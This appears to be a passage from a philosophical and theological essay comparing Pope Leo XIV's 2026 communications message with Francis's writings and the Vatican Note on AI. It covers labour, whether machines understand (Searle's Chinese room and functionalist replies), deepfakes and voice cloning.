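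Leo XIV did not get this comparison from Leo XIII, who barely discussed schooling in *Rerum novarum*. Leo XIII called his time an age of wider education, and he opposed putting young children in factories partly because early toil makes "any true education impossible". His remedies changed what people owed one another. A worker who could not read still had a claim to a living wage, and the employer had to meet it. Literacy mainly helps individuals cope with a situation others have created, so it is a milder lesson to draw from the industrial revolution. Leo XIV's phrase about how economic models might change goes a little further, since people who understand how a company makes its money are better placed to demand that it do so differently, but he does not say who should make the demand.

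The message covers work only narrowly. Besides his warnings about the creative industry and about training machines on masterpieces, Leo insists that journalists and other creators keep the authorship and "sovereign ownership" of their work. He does not mention wages, unemployment, working hours or unions. Even his concern for the creative industry is largely for audiences, whom he expects to become passive consumers of "unthought thoughts". He does not discuss how illustrators or translators will earn a living, and he regrets the decline of field reporting without mentioning the reporters who lost their jobs.

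The message comes closest to an argument from *Rerum novarum* in its demand about authorship. Leo XIII, defending smallholders against socialists, held that people put something of themselves into what they make and that it is unjust for others to take the fruits. The same reasoning would protect a novelist against a company that used her books to train a model. Leo XIV does not cite the passage and may not have had it in mind. He also does not say whether ownership means payment, a right to refuse, or only credit. His complaint about training cannot rest on ownership alone, because many masterpieces are long out of copyright.

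Leo most likely kept to media workers because World Communications Day is about the media. Francis did the same in his 2024 message for the day. Among his closing questions, he asked how to safeguard the dignity of workers in information and communication, but he did not go into employment in general. He had discussed automation and inequality in his peace message a few weeks earlier.

### Labour in the Note and the encyclical

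The two longer documents differ from the January message. *Antiqua et nova* discusses work in paragraphs 66 to 70, starting with how AI could raise productivity and create jobs. It then says that workers often have to adapt to the pace of machines, when it should be the other way round. It warns that if companies use AI to replace people instead of assisting them, most of the gain may go to a few, and human labour may lose its economic value. Because work helps people grow and form relationships as well as earn an income, the Note says, technology should not aim to replace more and more of it. It also calls on governments to give high priority to job security and just wages. None of these points appears in the January message, although the Note was a year old by then.

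Leo returned to the subject in the encyclical. In paragraphs 148 to 155, which are about work, he quotes the Note's warning about deskilled and closely watched workers. He also discusses unemployment and fair pay in the same chapter, which covers truth, work and freedom.

An essay on the Catholic website Catholic Stand (2026) credits Leo with several new ideas but finds this chapter the weakest part of the encyclical. It argues that on work he fell back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of *Rerum novarum* and of John Paul II's encyclical on human work. Those categories assume that people normally work for pay in an industrial economy, an arrangement that AI may end. The essay argues that Leo should have started from Genesis, where God places the first human in a garden "to till it and keep it" before anyone earns a wage. Work in that sense, as stewardship, care and worship,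 could outlast paid employment.

The criticism identifies the weakest point in the analogy with 1891, since Leo XIII's remedies presuppose employers who need workers. It does less damage to his reasoning, because his wage argument starts from a right to whatever a person needs to live, and he attached that right to wages only because the poor had no other means. If paid work became scarce, the right would remain and something else would have to satisfy it, perhaps a public income or a share in the ownership of the machines. Leo XIII would have found shared ownership easier to accept, since he was keen for workers to own property and disliked relief organised by the state. The essay's own proposal doesn't resolve how people would support themselves, since a person can find meaning in stewardship and worship and still be unable to pay the rent. The essay mentions a universal basic income only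 in passing.

### Whether the name foretold the message

The name Leo points to *Rerum novarum*, which is about labour, so one could say that the name foreshadowed Leo XIV's encyclical and had little to do with the message. The dates seem to support this. Leo signed the encyclical on an anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, as the Vatican noted, whereas the message kept its customary January date. A reader who knew only the May 2025 address would have expected something on jobs and wages, and would have found it in the encyclical.

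But Leo had named dignity and justice to the cardinals along with labour, and much of the message is about dignity. He may also have been saving labour for the encyclical, which he had probably begun by January, since it followed only four months later. Guzik (2026), in *We are not created for algorithms, but human encounter*, gave the message more weight, calling it a "programmatic document" in which Leo responded to the modern world as Leo XIII had to the industrial revolution.

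Guzik's comparison holds for the way the message assigns duties. Leo XIII told employers, workers and the state what each owed, and Leo XIV did much the same with platforms, developers, legislators and the media. The comparison fails on what the weaker side can do for itself. In 1891 Leo XIII told workers to organise, and considered their associations more important than any other kind. In January 2026 Leo XIV told users to learn how the systems work and to protect their own faces and voices. He hoped that families, communities and associations would develop healthier habits of communication, but he did not suggest that they bargain with anyone. On labour and collective action, then, the name Leo fits the encyclical better than the message, although the message already expressed the concern for dignity that he had announced along with the name.

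## Human intelligence and its imitation by machines

Leo XIV's advice that people learn how AI systems work rests on the view that machines imitate human intelligence without having it. Francis stated this view in a few sentences in 2024, the two dicasteries argued for it at length in 2025, and Leo mostly assumed it in January 2026 before returning to it in the encyclical.

### A misleading word

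In the 2024 message, Francis objected to the word "intelligence" and said that "machine learning" was the more correct term. His account of the terms' history is doubtful, since the researchers who gathered at Dartmouth in 1956 already called their subject artificial intelligence, and machine learning is one branch of it. The change would also not help much, because "learning" is as human a word as "intelligence". His main point, for which he gave no argument, was that machines can store and correlate far more data than people can, but only human beings can make sense of it.

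The Vatican's Note starts from the definition that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote for the Dartmouth workshop, "making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent" in a human. This is the functional view of intelligence, in which a system is intelligent if it performs tasks that need intelligence in people, however it does so. Alan Turing had proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. A machine passes if people cannot tell its side of a written conversation from a human's.

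The dicasteries' reasoning in paragraphs 10 to 35 runs roughly as follows:

1. In AI research, a system counts as intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it produces them.
2. In human beings, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. It includes grasping truth as well as reasoning towards it, and people exercise it through their bodies and with one another.
3. AI systems process data by computation. They have no body, no life history and no openness to truth.
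4. AI therefore reproduces some results of human intelligence without the faculty that yields them in people.
5. So AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

The dicasteries object that the Turing test measures only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious feeling. This is somewhat unfair to Turing, because his test puts no limit on the conversation, and an examiner could ask about a poem, a bereavement or a prayer. Their objection that the test ignores how a machine arrives at its answers is stronger. A student who has memorised the answers to an exam can score as well as one who understands the subject, and teachers rightly care about the difference.

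### Intellect, reason and the body

The second premise comes largely from Thomas Aquinas, whose feast day is the date on the Note. Aquinas held that a single human intelligence works in two ways. Reason (*ratio*) goes step by step and ends in a judgement. Intellect (*intellectus*) simply sees that something is true, and the dicasteries say that this seeing comes before argument and supports it. A person following a proof, for example, has to see at some point that one line follows from another, because if every step needed a further argument, she would never finish.

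If Aquinas is right, a machine that only carries out steps has something like reason but nothing like intellect. The dicasteries come close to saying this in a footnote, which allows that machines may do "calculative" thinking but not critical thinking. They also count willing, loving, choosing and desiring as part of being rational. Their examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say.

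The dicasteries also link human intelligence to the body. It grows through sensation, emotion and contact with other people, whereas AI learns from recorded data. They write that people can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device that works only with data can match this.

Aquinas thought that angels were intelligent and had no bodies. On Catholic premises, then, a machine's lack of a body can show that it is not intelligent in the human way, but not that it is not intelligent at all. For the stronger conclusion, the dicasteries need paragraph 17, where they say that the intellect's ability to reach beyond the material world belongs to the soul. This completes the argument for readers who believe in such a soul. Other readers have only the argument about the body, and engineers can give a computer a body by putting it in a robot. The dicasteries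 also hoped to persuade people outside the Church, who are most likely to reject the argument at this point.

### Syntax and semantics

In his January message, Leo XIV condensed all this into two remarks. He criticized systems that offer statistical probability as knowledge, and he warned that naive reliance on AI can erode people's ability to "distinguish between syntax and semantics", meaning between the rules for arranging symbols and what the symbols mean.

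The second remark is about people, who may stop noticing the difference, but it makes little sense unless AI systems handle syntax and lack semantics, which Leo does not say outright. Andrea Tornielli (2025) had written a year earlier in *AI*, his summary of the Note for the Vatican's newspaper, that AI remains confined to the logical-mathematical sphere and has no "semantic understanding of reality". In footnote 40 of the Note, the dicasteries describe semantic understanding as the ability to grasp a message through its material form, such as computer code, and say that this ability requires a personal subject.

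The American philosopher John Searle made this pair of terms famous. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had developed to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Enthusiasts concluded from such answers that the program understood the story.

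Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and people give him three batches of Chinese writing along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He does not know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to people outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories. In the Chinese case he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

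He later restated the argument in more general terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols according to their shape. Minds have contents, which are about something. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, so programs by themselves are not enough for minds. The thought experiment is meant to support the claim about syntax, on which the argument mostly depends.

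Searle's view only partly supports the Vatican's. He thought that brains are machines that think, and that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He explained what programs lack in terms of biology. The dicasteries agree with him about programs, but they attribute the human intellect to the soul.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. Many of them reply to Searle that the man in the room corresponds only to a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rules and the records, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and the records, did all the work in his head and left the room, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

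The philosopher David Cole has a good answer to Searle's Chinese Room argument, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao, the replies will express memories and opinions that Searle does not have. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, even when all the processing happens in his head. His ignorance of Chinese is therefore no evidence against that understanding, just as the inability of individual neurons to understand English is no evidence that an English speaker doesn't.

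Functionalists also deny that a running program is only syntax, because a computer is a physical system whose states cause other states. David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and therefore following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. On several theories of meaning, the right causal connections give a state its content. A state in a system might mean "kiwi" because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless", or because real kiwis reliably cause it. Neither explanation requires the system to be made of living cells.

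The functionalists' hardest question is why we should demand more of a machine than of other people, whom everyone judges to understand by what they say and do. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to other people, not how we know that they have it. But if two creatures behaved in exactly the same way and only one "really" understood, no predator, mate or neighbour could tell them apart, so evolution could not have favoured the one that understood. Understanding in this sense would be undetectable and unnecessary for using language.

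The Vatican faces the same question. If grasping a truth affects what a person can do, then a machine that can do all the same things has some claim to grasp truths too. If it has no effect, nobody can tell from the outside who grasps truths. The dicasteries could reply that each of us knows from the inside what it is to understand something, and that other people share our nature, so it is much safer to credit them with understanding than to credit a machine. This reply is reasonable, but it better supports doubting that machines understand than flatly denying it, as the Note does.

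A critic could also say the dispute is only about the meaning of a word. The psychologist Steven Pinker said something like this about Searle, whom he accused of merely exploring how English speakers use "understand". The dicasteries think the definition matters because they fear that people who define intelligence by performance will come to value one another by performance too. This fear is reasonable, but it is a reason to keep human worth separate from intelligence, however intelligent machines turn out to be.

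Within weeks of Leo's message, the journal *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the paper argues that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people make fair comparisons and set aside their bias towards humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses them of changing the historical meaning of "general intelligence" and of confusing ever better statistical approximations with intelligence itself. His point about statistics is much like Leo's, but he also objects that success on individual, often well-known tasks is too little evidence of general intelligence. Stronger results on a wider range of unfamiliar tasks could in principle answer that objection, whereas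 no test result could answer the dicasteries' objection.

### What AI can do and what it is

Claims about what AI can do have often been wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room thought experiment in 2001 because he thought a program that could converse so well was close to science fiction. Some of the Note's description of AI is also out of date. In paragraph 8, the dicasteries wrote that AI systems typically have one limited function, such as translating languages, classifying images or answering questions, but a single general-purpose model now does all three. In paragraphs 98 and 99 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo restates the difference between human intelligence and its imitation, and warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly.

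His warning applies to claims about abilities, not to the claim that AI is not a form of intelligence, which is about what a machine is. The essay *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the Note, calls the difference between AI and human intelligence "one of substance, not of degree" and compares AI to a high-speed train. The train goes much faster than we can on foot, but somebody still has to decide which cities it should connect. The comparison suits speed better than thinking, because an AI model, unlike a train, can propose a route and argue for it.

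Mathematics is a good place to test the two kinds of claim. AI systems have solved open problems in the field, and even Marcus accepts that some of the solutions are correct. If a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, accepts one of these proofs, then the proof is valid even if the model chose each line because it was probable. Leo's complaint about statistics therefore applies to answers that nobody has checked, but not to everything a statistical system can produce.

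The proof fits the dicasteries' claim in the Note that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework", but it fits less well with what they say about creativity. They describe human intelligence as capable of surprising insights, and in footnote 40 they define creativity mainly as offering an original viewpoint on reality and say that its full realisation depends on a personal subject. But proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades often takes a new idea. If the dicasteries call the machine's idea fully creative, they have to give up the claim that full creativity needs a person. They can keep the claim by saying that only a person's idea can be fully creative, but then it is true only by definition.

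It is harder to say whether the model understands its own proof. In Aquinas's terms, a written proof is reason laid out step by step. The proof checker can verify it without grasping anything, which supports Searle's view by showing that a program can handle a proof correctly using only the shape of its symbols. A functionalist would question the model as an examiner questions a doctoral student, asking why the argument needs a particular assumption, whether the method would work on a neighbouring problem, and what the main idea is in two sentences. Good answers are the only evidence of understanding that examiners ever have. The dicasteries could accept every answer and still hold that the model understands nothing. Their claim is therefore very hard to refute, but it also doesn't help predict what such a model will be able to do next.

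In paragraph 32, the dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or the ability to form authentic relationships. This statement is hard to classify as a claim about either present or permanent limits. If "replicate" means matching human performance, progress could make the part about discernment outdated. A system might one day give moral advice as sound as an experienced confessor's, and the dicasteries could accept this while still denying that it was a moral agent. But they do not regard authentic relationships as a performance, and elsewhere in the Note they write that AI can only simulate relationships, without suggesting that this might change. "Currently" was probably a sensible caution about moral discernment that should not have covered the rest of the sentence.

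### Handing over one's thinking

The warning against handing one's thinking over to machines would hold even if machines could think. A student whose friend writes all her essays will learn very little, however well the friend understands the subject.

Leo warns against treating AI as an "oracle" because it makes errors and because people who rely on it lose their own ability to think. As AI improves, the first reason weakens but the second grows stronger, since people have fewer occasions to make the effort of thinking. Leo relies mainly on the second reason. He writes that the question is what human beings can achieve by growing in humanity and knowledge, not what machines can or will be able to do.

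Francis did not raise this worry in his 2024 message, which dealt with thinking as something people do together. He feared groupthink and that a select few would condition everyone else's thought, and he hoped that all people might instead take part in developing thought. The dicasteries introduced the worry about individual skills in paragraph 81 of the Note, where they warned that extensive use of AI in education could erode students' ability to do some things by themselves. Leo extended the warning to everyone and to more kinds of skill, including emotional and communication skills.

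Leo claims "abundant evidence" that social media algorithms reward quick emotions, but he is more cautious about AI, writing only that reliance on it "can" erode thinking and, in the long run, "threatens" to diminish skills. The caution is right, because claims like these are hard to test. People who lean heavily on chatbots may have had weaker skills or less time to begin with, so comparing heavy and light users proves little. A convincing experiment would assign the tool at random, let people work with it for a while, and then test everyone without it, since work done with the tool doesn't measure people's own abilities. If those who had used the tool then did worse than the others, that would be evidence of harm. Even so, a trial of a few weeks could not confirm Leo's claim about the long run, and findings about beginners might not apply to experts who learned their skills before AI arrived.

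*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 82 that some AI systems help people develop critical thinking, but that many others merely provide answers. Leo's January message does not make this distinction. If the earlier document is right, the harm to critical thinking depends on how a system is designed. A tutoring program that withholds the solution and asks a further question should do less damage than a chatbot that writes the essay, and researchers could test this by giving each tool to a different group of students.

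People have always handed work over to tools, and Francis described AI as the latest in a line of human instruments that began with prehistoric extensions of the arm. Losing a skill this way is not always a harm. Most people do less arithmetic in their heads than they would without calculators, and few of them regret it. But analytical thinking differs from long division because people need it to use AI well. Someone who cannot judge a source cannot check what an AI system says. Leo also has a religious reason for not neglecting the mind, which he regards as a talent that God has given people to develop. He would presumably object to neglecting it even if AI never made a mistake. Readers who do not share his faith may find this reason unpersuasive, but they can still accept the practical one.

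### Schools and AI literacy

In paragraphs 77 to 84 of the Vatican's Note, the dicasteries describe education as work on the head, the heart and the hands together, rather than just passing on facts. They put the relationship between teacher and student at the centre. A teacher who is physically present can make students want to learn by showing them what it is like to enjoy finding things out, and the dicasteries do not think AI can replicate this.

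The Note still allows for AI in the classroom. AI can widen access to education, adapt to individual students and give immediate feedback, provided that students use it within an existing relationship with a teacher. The Note says these benefits matter most where students need individual attention or resources are scarce. But schools with few resources often have too few teachers, so the condition is hardest to meet where AI would help most. The Note does not say whether a child with no teacher should have an AI tutor.

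Its most definite rule is that people should always be open about using AI in education and research. The dicasteries expect clearer distinctions between proper and improper uses to emerge with time, and they ask Catholic universities to study the question. Quoting Francis's peace message, they say teaching people to use AI should aim above all at critical thinking.

Leo keeps this aim in January but changes the setting. He mentions educators only in a list of groups that should cooperate. Instead of a student whom a teacher helps to grow, he has in mind a user who must deal with a powerful industry. This user needs to judge whether a source is trustworthy, whose interests may lie behind the selection of information, and what psychological mechanisms are at work. The change is surely due partly to the occasion, since a message about the media is more relevant to audiences than to classrooms.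 But something is lost, because the dicasteries had explained that people learn critical thinking from other people, while Leo mostly lists what they should know.

Leo's hope that AI literacy will help people treat the systems as tools reflects the claim about intelligence. Schools can teach much of this without settling the argument between Searle and his critics over whether a machine could ever understand anything. Pupils need to know roughly how a language model produces its answers, and that a fluent answer may be false. A Catholic school may want to add what Aquinas thought about the intellect, but a state school could teach the rest without it.

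Leo devoted nine paragraphs of the encyclical (139 to 147) to schools, immediately before the eight on work. An encyclical carries more weight than an annual message.

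## Heart, face and voice: the person and the counterfeit

Francis and Leo XIV agreed that AI only imitates human intelligence. But Francis's account of the human being in 2024 started from the heart, while Leo's in 2026 started from the face and the voice and hardly mentioned the heart.

### From the heart to the face

Francis introduced the subject of the heart through Romano Guardini's *Letters from Lake Como*. Guardini advised readers not to reject the new for the sake of a beautiful world that was going to disappear anyway, but to watch for whatever was destructive in the new. He thought people could solve the problems of technology only by starting from their own humanity, and he hoped for a new kind of human being with a deeper spirituality and more "freedom and interiority". Francis located this interiority in the heart as the Bible describes it, the place where people decide freely,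 feel and desire, and above all meet God.

Francis defined the wisdom of the heart as a virtue that lets people connect their decisions with the consequences, their past with their future, and their individuality with their membership of a community. He drew on the Old Testament to explain how people acquire it. In the Book of Wisdom, wisdom seeks out those who are worthy of it. In Proverbs it is found with people who take advice, and in the First Book of Kings Solomon asks God for a listening heart. Francis regarded this wisdom as a gift of the Holy Spirit, so he had a religious reason for thinking that nobody could get it from a machine.

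Francis used the image of the heart before he applied it to AI. In a footnote to his 2024 message, he linked it to his messages of 2022, on hearing with the ear of the heart, and 2023, on speaking to the heart. The title of his last one, *Condividete con mitezza la speranza che sta nei vostri cuori* (2025), ends with the Italian word for "hearts". Leo's message, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), ended this four-year run of titles that mention the heart. In the Italian original, the word for "heart" occurs only in set phrases, as when he writes that the heads of platforms have their children's welfare "a cuore" ("at heart").

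The two images suit different worries. Francis feared that calculation would damage people from within by reducing individuals to data and thinking to a mechanical process. His image was the heart, which he thought machines would never have. Leo, who wrote of faces and voices, was more concerned with what passes between people. They cannot see each other's hearts, but they recognise one another by face and voice, and software can now imitate both well. The difference is one of emphasis, since Francis also wrote that good information needs "sensitivity to faces and facial expressions", and Leo wrote that people live out their humanity through love.

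Both images rest on the account of the person in paragraphs 16 to 20 of the Vatican's Note. The dicasteries write that spirit and matter form a single nature, and they reject the idea that the body is a shell around an inner core. People live out their relationships with God and with others through their bodies. The dicasteries ground these relationships in the Trinity, the Christian belief that God is three persons who give themselves to one another in love, and add that love of God is inseparable from love of neighbour. On this view, the face is one of the ways a person's inner life reaches other people, so the images of heart and face are compatible.

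The same view helps explain why copying a face might matter morally. If the body were only a shell, copying someone's face would take nothing important from them. But the dicasteries were writing about bodies, and a picture of a face is not part of anyone's body, so the argument needs a further step. The best one is probably that people respond to the picture as they would to the person, so whoever controls the picture can change how others treat that person.

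### Prósōpon and persona

Leo's opening depends heavily on the history of two words, and scholars would accept only some of that history. Anthony Grant, in his entry *person* for the World Loanword Database, translates the Greek *prósōpon* as "face" and, by extension, "mask", which supports Leo's translation. Leo's statement that the ancient Greeks used the word to define the human person is more doubtful. Joseph Ratzinger, who later became Benedict XVI, argued in *Concerning the notion of person in theology* that Christian thinkers took a word of no importance to philosophers and gave it a new meaning to explain what God is and who Christ is. He traced the concept to a technique of ancient literary scholars, who studied the roles through which poets turned a story into dialogue. This account would suit Leo's purpose, since it connects being a person with speaking and being spoken to, but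 it makes the concept Christian rather than Greek.

Leo's Latin etymology is weaker. He derives *persona* from *per-sonare*, "to sound through", an idea at least as old as Gavius Bassus, a Roman writer on the origins of words. Aulus Gellius quotes him with admiration in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). Bassus explained that an actor's mask covers the whole head and leaves a single opening for the voice, which makes it clearer and more resonant. *Persona* has a long *o* where the verb has a short one, and Bassus simply attributed this to the way the word was formed. Grant calls the derivation a folk etymology and thinks the word may have entered Latin through the Etruscan *phersu*. Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, also made fun of such explanations in his *Institutio Oratoria*. One of the writers he mocked for being too proud of their own cleverness was a Gavius, probably the same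 man.

The original meaning of *persona* is also awkward for Leo. Cordes (2025) writes in *Roman Concepts of the Literary Persona and Transtextuality* that the word first meant the mask, then the role and the character the actor played. A mask covers the wearer's face with another and lets the wearer speak as someone else. The original *persona* was therefore closer to a deepfake than to "the unmistakable sound of someone's voice", although a theatre audience knew it was watching a masked actor.

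None of this weakens the argument much, because the origin of a word cannot establish what a person is. Leo's argument depends on two other claims. The first is that people meet and recognise each other largely by face and voice, which anyone can confirm. The second is that God made human beings in his image and called them to life by speaking to them, which is Catholic doctrine and does not depend on Latin. Leo uses the etymologies to introduce the subject, as a preacher might. Francis had used one as well, connecting *sapere*, the Latin root of the Italian word for wisdom, with *sapor*, "flavour", because wisdom gives life flavour.

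Gregory of Nyssa matters more, though his link to the face is clearer in Italian than in English. In the English footnote, God made love "to be our feature too". In the Vatican's Italian text, God put this trait "sul nostro volto", on our face, so an Italian reader can see why Leo chose the passage. The trait is love in both versions, so the face is partly a figure of speech. Gregory's words support the claim that people resemble God when they love, but they do not show that the shape of a face or the pitch of a voice is sacred apart from the person it belongs to.

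### Custodire

The English title has a narrower meaning than the Italian one. "Preserving" suggests keeping something unchanged, whereas *custodire* means to guard or look after. Leo uses the verb or its noun, *custodia*, six times in the body of the message. The English translators used "preserve", "safeguard" and "cherish" for these words, so an English reader would not notice that they express one idea.

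Italian Catholics know the verb *custodire* from Genesis 2:15, the verse about tilling and keeping the garden. The Vatican's Note cites this verse in its first paragraph, and paragraph 25 interprets tilling and keeping as using intelligence and skill to care for creation and develop it. Leo does not cite the verse, and *custodire* is a common word, so he may not have intended an allusion. If he did, he changed what people are asked to look after, from a garden to themselves and one another. That is closer to Cain's question in Genesis 4, whether he is his brother's keeper, where Italian Bibles use the related noun *custode*. Either way, the emphasis on care fits Leo's stated wish that people guide innovation rather than stop it.

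The word appeared again in May in a more authoritative text, the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. Its Italian subtitle, printed in Pope Leo XIV's *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica “Magnifica Humanitas” del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (2026), is "sulla custodia della persona umana", on safeguarding the human person. This extended the January message's concern for faces and voices to the whole person.

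On 22 May, three days before the encyclical came out, Leo explained what he thought this care required. He was speaking to participants in a conference on media and digital literacy, named after the January message, which the Dicastery for Communication had just held with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. In *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (Pope Leo XIV, 2026), he described an "eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human". He said that truly preserving anyone's face and voice "must necessarily entail an encounter" with Christ. He also returned to Francis's image of the heart, saying that the human heart cannot understand its own worth apart from the heart of Christ.

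Leo asked for more in the May address than in the January message. In January he wrote that God had made himself known in the voice and face of Jesus, but he asked nothing religious of companies or lawmakers. In May he told the conference that lessons in digital literacy should also teach people "the truth about God and about humanity". He was probably telling a Church conference what the Church in particular could add, rather than claiming that only believers can protect people's faces and voices. That claim would be wrong, since a law against voice fraud works the same way whoever drafts it. He also quoted the Second Vatican Council's teaching that Christ has in some way united himself with every human being, so his reason for protecting people applies to those who do not share his faith.

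### Stolen faces and voices

Both popes had been victims of the kind of forgery they wrote about. Francis mentioned deepfakes, adding in brackets, "I too have been an object of this", and then described recordings that use people's voices to say things they never said. Wooden (2025) reported in *Pope's communications day theme focuses on using media responsibly* that Leo had been the subject of dozens of deepfake videos by September 2025. Two weeks after his election, the Dicastery for Communication had already warned the public about fake videos of him and about photographs and quotations manipulated or generated with AI.

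Francis allowed that simulation can be useful in certain fields, but called it perverse when it distorts people's relationships with others and with reality. The Vatican's Note repeats this phrase in paragraph 88 and describes the harm in more detail. An artificial picture does real damage to the person it shows, and the dicasteries write of "deep scars" and of wounds to human dignity. It also damages everyone else's trust. Once people know that any recording may be false, they begin to question everything they see and hear, and groups settle on their own versions of the facts.

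Leo adds a warning that AI can deceive people by "usurping our faces and voices". The Italian verb, *appropriandosi*, means that AI takes them for itself. The Vatican's earlier announcement, *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025), had mentioned simulated voices and faces only as a way to amplify disinformation. The Vatican also warned there that AI can invade "people's privacy and intimacy without their consent", and Leo reused those words in January to explain what is wrong with deepfakes.

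A pornographic deepfake clearly labelled as fake shows why the addition matters. It deceives nobody, so an objection to false images does not apply, yet it plainly wrongs the woman whose face it uses. The dicasteries could say that it wounds her dignity, and Leo's verb helps to explain how. Someone has taken the features by which other people know her and used them to show her doing something she did not choose.

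But taking cannot be the whole explanation. Impressionists borrow other people's voices and cartoonists borrow their faces, usually without asking, and few people would want to ban either. Leo doesn't discuss satire, but to distinguish a caricature from the pornographic video, he would have to ask what the imitation does to the person, as the dicasteries do. His verb also doesn't fit the "virtual influencers" he mentions, if their faces belong to nobody. The problem with them is that followers may mistake them for human beings.

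### Invented facts and missing reporters

Deepfakes are usually made to deceive, but a language model can also produce falsehoods that nobody intended. Paragraph 86 of the Vatican's Note calls this "hallucination" and says it is hard to prevent, because producing content that resembles human work is central to what generative AI does. The Note considers deliberate manipulation more troubling. Leo was also concerned with unintended falsehoods when he wrote about systems that present probability as knowledge. The English version of his message says their output is sometimes "outright delusions", but the Italian has *allucinazioni*, the usual technical term. In 2024, Francis had not treated unintended errors separately. He called false stories of every kind "cognitive pollution", and was at least as worried about editors who would pass on unverified data.

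As the technology improves, the danger that Leo describes as usurping faces and voices could grow while the danger from hallucinations shrinks. Developers can make a model more accurate, and users can check its answers against another source, but the same progress makes forgeries harder to spot.

Both popes thought reporters in the field were part of the answer, but for different reasons. Francis recalled the reporters injured or killed so that others could see what they had seen. He believed people grasp the absurdity of war only through direct contact with the suffering of children, women and men, and he welcomed AI in journalism provided it supported work on the ground and did not eliminate it. Leo valued field reporters for gathering and checking information, and thought their decline could add to people's mistrust, confusion and insecurity.

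So Francis valued reporters chiefly as witnesses, while Leo valued them chiefly as checkers. AI threatens the checker's job more directly, since software can compare photographs, dates and documents, often faster than a person can, but it cannot be in a hospital to witness a bombing. Leo could have based Francis's argument on his own description of the face as "the place of presence and relationship", because a war reporter is present to the people she writes about, but he does not make the connection. The dicasteries' five paragraphs on misinformation do not mention reporters and put the duty to verify on everyone who produces or shares AI content.

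That duty has limits, which may be why Leo later described truth as a common good in paragraphs 132 to 138 of *Magnifica humanitas*. He had already called information "a public good" in January. A careful reader can check the sources of one article, but she can't alone restore a town's confidence in its newspaper, or make a court believe a genuine video once everyone assumes videos are fake, because that sort of trust has to be shared. The dicasteries made a similar point when they wrote that fake media weaken the mutual ties on which society depends. If they and Leo are right, teaching individuals to spot fakes, which takes up much of the January message, will not be enough without institutions that people have reason to believe.

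### A patient's voice, a licensed clone and a virtual pope

None of the documents discusses a synthetic voice for someone who can no longer speak. Suppose a woman with a degenerative disease records herself while she still can, and a program later reads out what she types in something like her old voice. Francis's allowance for useful simulation seems to cover this. So does the hope in paragraph 72 of the Vatican's Note that AI will help relationships between patients and their carers without replacing those relationships. Leo should have no objection either, because nobody has usurped anything and the program lets her family hear her again.

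The case becomes harder if the program starts to finish her sentences, because some of the words would no longer be hers even though the sound still would be. Leo's account of the voice doesn't distinguish the sound from the words. They usually go together, but AI can separate them. His remarks elsewhere in the message on "unthought thoughts" suggest that the words matter more. A flat, robotic voice that conveyed what she meant would then serve her better than a perfect copy of her voice speaking words the program had guessed.

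Her illness also shows a weakness in Leo's image. He calls faces and voices "the defining elements of every encounter with others", but some people have never spoken, and paralysis has left others without facial expression. He cannot mean that they are less fully persons, and the Note's teaching that dignity does not depend on abilities rules that out. Face and voice have to stand for every way of being present to other people, including signing and typing. Francis's image of the heart needs no such adjustment, because everyone has a heart in the biblical sense.

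An actor who licenses a clone of her voice for audiobooks has given the consent that Leo found missing in deepfakes. Her consent might not satisfy Francis, who objected to recordings in which a voice says things the person never said, since a clone does that in every sentence. His objection is much weaker if she has approved the text and listeners know they are hearing a clone. It is strong again if she has sold the voice outright and the buyer can make it endorse a casino or a political party. Leo doesn't say whether people may sell their voices, but his premise that a voice is a gift its owner has to look after suggests that she may lend it for a purpose but not give up all control over it. A singer's heirs would face a similar question after her death, without being able to ask her.

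In his July 2025 interview with Elise Allen, which Catholic News Service reported, Leo said that someone had asked him to authorise "an artificial me", so that anybody could sign on to a website, have a personal audience with the pope and get answers from the AI. He refused, and said that if anyone should not have an avatar, "the pope is high on the list".

The developer had asked for Leo's consent, so the usual objection to imitating a person did not apply. Leo could have agreed and insisted on a notice telling visitors that they were talking to software. His stated worry was that such projects create "a fake world and then you wonder, what is the truth?" A notice would deal with part of that worry, but people could quote an invented answer in the pope's voice without the notice, and it could soon pass for something he had taught. Catholics give weight to what a pope says because he has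 said it, so the risk is greater for him than for most public figures.

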